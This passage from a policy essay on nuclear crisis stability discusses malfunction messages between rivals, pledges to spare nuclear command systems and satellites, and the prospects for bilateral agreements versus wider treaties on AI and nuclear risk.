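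A message that explains the technical cause of a fault also reveals a weakness. A rival that learns which lighting conditions fool a classifier could recreate them. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A first message could therefore report the action and leave out the technical cause.

### Would a rival believe it was a malfunction?

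Governments have often rejected such explanations. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States said its planners had used outdated maps, but China refused to accept this. In 2023 China said the balloon over the United States was a civilian airship that had blown off course. American officials called it a spy balloon, although they later said wind might have changed its route. After the BrahMos accident, Pakistan called India's account inadequate and asked for a joint investigation.

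None of these disputes led to war, so a government can wait without fully believing an explanation. But in each case the rival could see that no larger attack was under way. An explanation would be harder to accept while bombers were still in the air.

Visibly recalling bombers launched by mistake might reassure a rival more than a message would, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's bombers are part of an attack. A government that had sent them up by mistake would say so 90% of the time, but an attacker might falsely claim a mistake half the time. By Bayes' rule, the message lowers the leader's estimate only to 19%. Suppose the bombers then turn back where the leader's radars can see them. If a government that had made a mistake would order this 90% of the time and an attacker only 5%, the estimate falls to about 1%.

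A malfunction message should therefore come with an action that would put a real attacker at a disadvantage, such as recalling aircraft or keeping submarines in port. The message should arrive early, because an explanation two days later looks like an excuse. Both governments could agree on suitable actions in peacetime and practise them. They should also agree never to use a malfunction message as cover for an attack, though neither could be sure the other would keep that promise.

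### Leaving warning and command systems alone

A pledge not to attack a rival's NC3 would reduce the chance that officers mistake a broken satellite for the start of a war. It would also weaken the fear that pushes leaders to fire early. Existing agreements protect only parts of such systems. New START banned interference with the satellites and other technical means that each side used to verify it, but that protection ended with the treaty. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. The agreement covers facilities such as reactors and enrichment plants but not command centres.

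In 2021 a joint study group from the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies recommended that the United States and China show restraint in cyber operations against each other's nuclear command. Each state would find it hard to check that the other was complying. It might discover an intrusion, but finding none would be weak evidence of restraint. The temptation to cheat would also be strong. In the war game by Schneider and colleagues, most teams with a cyber weapon used it in the second crisis.

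Military planners object that many of these satellites and networks are also conventional targets, so a pledge could require a state to spare equipment that was causing it to lose the war. Either side could also route ordinary military traffic through a protected satellite to protect that traffic from attack.

Supporters can reply that a pledge could cover a short list of equipment whose loss would cause the most nuclear alarm. States could also separate nuclear and conventional functions. The United States now carries nuclear and tactical communications on the same satellites but is developing separate ones. Separation answers the objection for equipment with only a nuclear role. The objection remains strong for satellites that do both jobs, and a pledge would probably fail in a long conventional war. It could still prevent an attack in the first days, when leaders know least about a rival's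 intentions.

**Satellite tests.** In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than 35 other states have since done the same. Russia and China have not. Compliance is easy to check because a destructive test leaves debris that radars can track. The promise does not ban owning or using the missiles, and it does not cover lasers or jammers. Its direct effect on nuclear warning is small because most infrared warning satellites orbit far above the debris of past tests. Russia and China prefer a broader treaty on weapons in space, but the United States and Israel cast the only votes against the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on preventing an arms race in space.

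James Acton and two colleagues proposed in 2021 that the United States, Russia and China keep their satellites at least a set distance from each other's high-altitude satellites. A satellite closing at ten metres a second would take nearly three hours to cross 100 kilometres, long enough for the other state to call its owner and ask why it was approaching. States could check compliance with telescopes and radars. They would have to give up some of the close inspections they now use to learn what foreign satellites do.

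No agreement between nuclear rivals specifically limits quantum sensing or code-breaking. A ban on sensitive magnetometers would be almost unenforceable because geologists and doctors use them too. During the Cold War, arms-control specialists proposed ocean sanctuaries in which neither side would hunt the other's missile submarines. Such sanctuaries could cover quantum sensors without having to define the technology, but each state would have to trust its rival to stay out, since hunters can operate silently. Limits on code-breaking would also depend on trust, because reading a message leaves no trace. A promise not to forge nuclear command messages is more realistic, because a discovered forgery would be evidence of a breach.

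### Pledges, agreements and treaties

| Form | Speed | Verification | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge | Days to months | Good for visible acts such as satellite tests, poor for software | Modest, and a successor can drop it |
| Agreement between rivals | Ten months from the Cuban crisis to a working hotline, but often years | Good for notices and drills, poor for AI | Largest for misread actions, if both sides practise |
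| Wider treaty | Usually many years | Depends on inspections, which nobody has worked out for AI | Small at first, with possible influence on later policy |

Agreements between rivals are the most promising measure because only the two sides in a crisis can explain their actions to each other, but they are easily interrupted. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) recounts that Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, and that China did not follow up on a November 2023 meeting because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. On 19 November 2026 the three countries announced a new dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not set out any steps. Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. An analysis summarised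 in Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين* points out that the joint statement did not create one, and recommends emergency channels with regular tests, which would quickly show how serious the proposal is.

Wider treaties are the least likely to succeed in the short term. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to discuss autonomous weapons, and nearly 100 wanted binding rules soon. But the talks require consensus, and the United States, Israel and Russia objected. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the delegates gave themselves two more years and that the result may not be binding. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

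States without nuclear weapons can act together more easily. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reports that 75 of them called for full human control and warned about AI in nuclear command at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.
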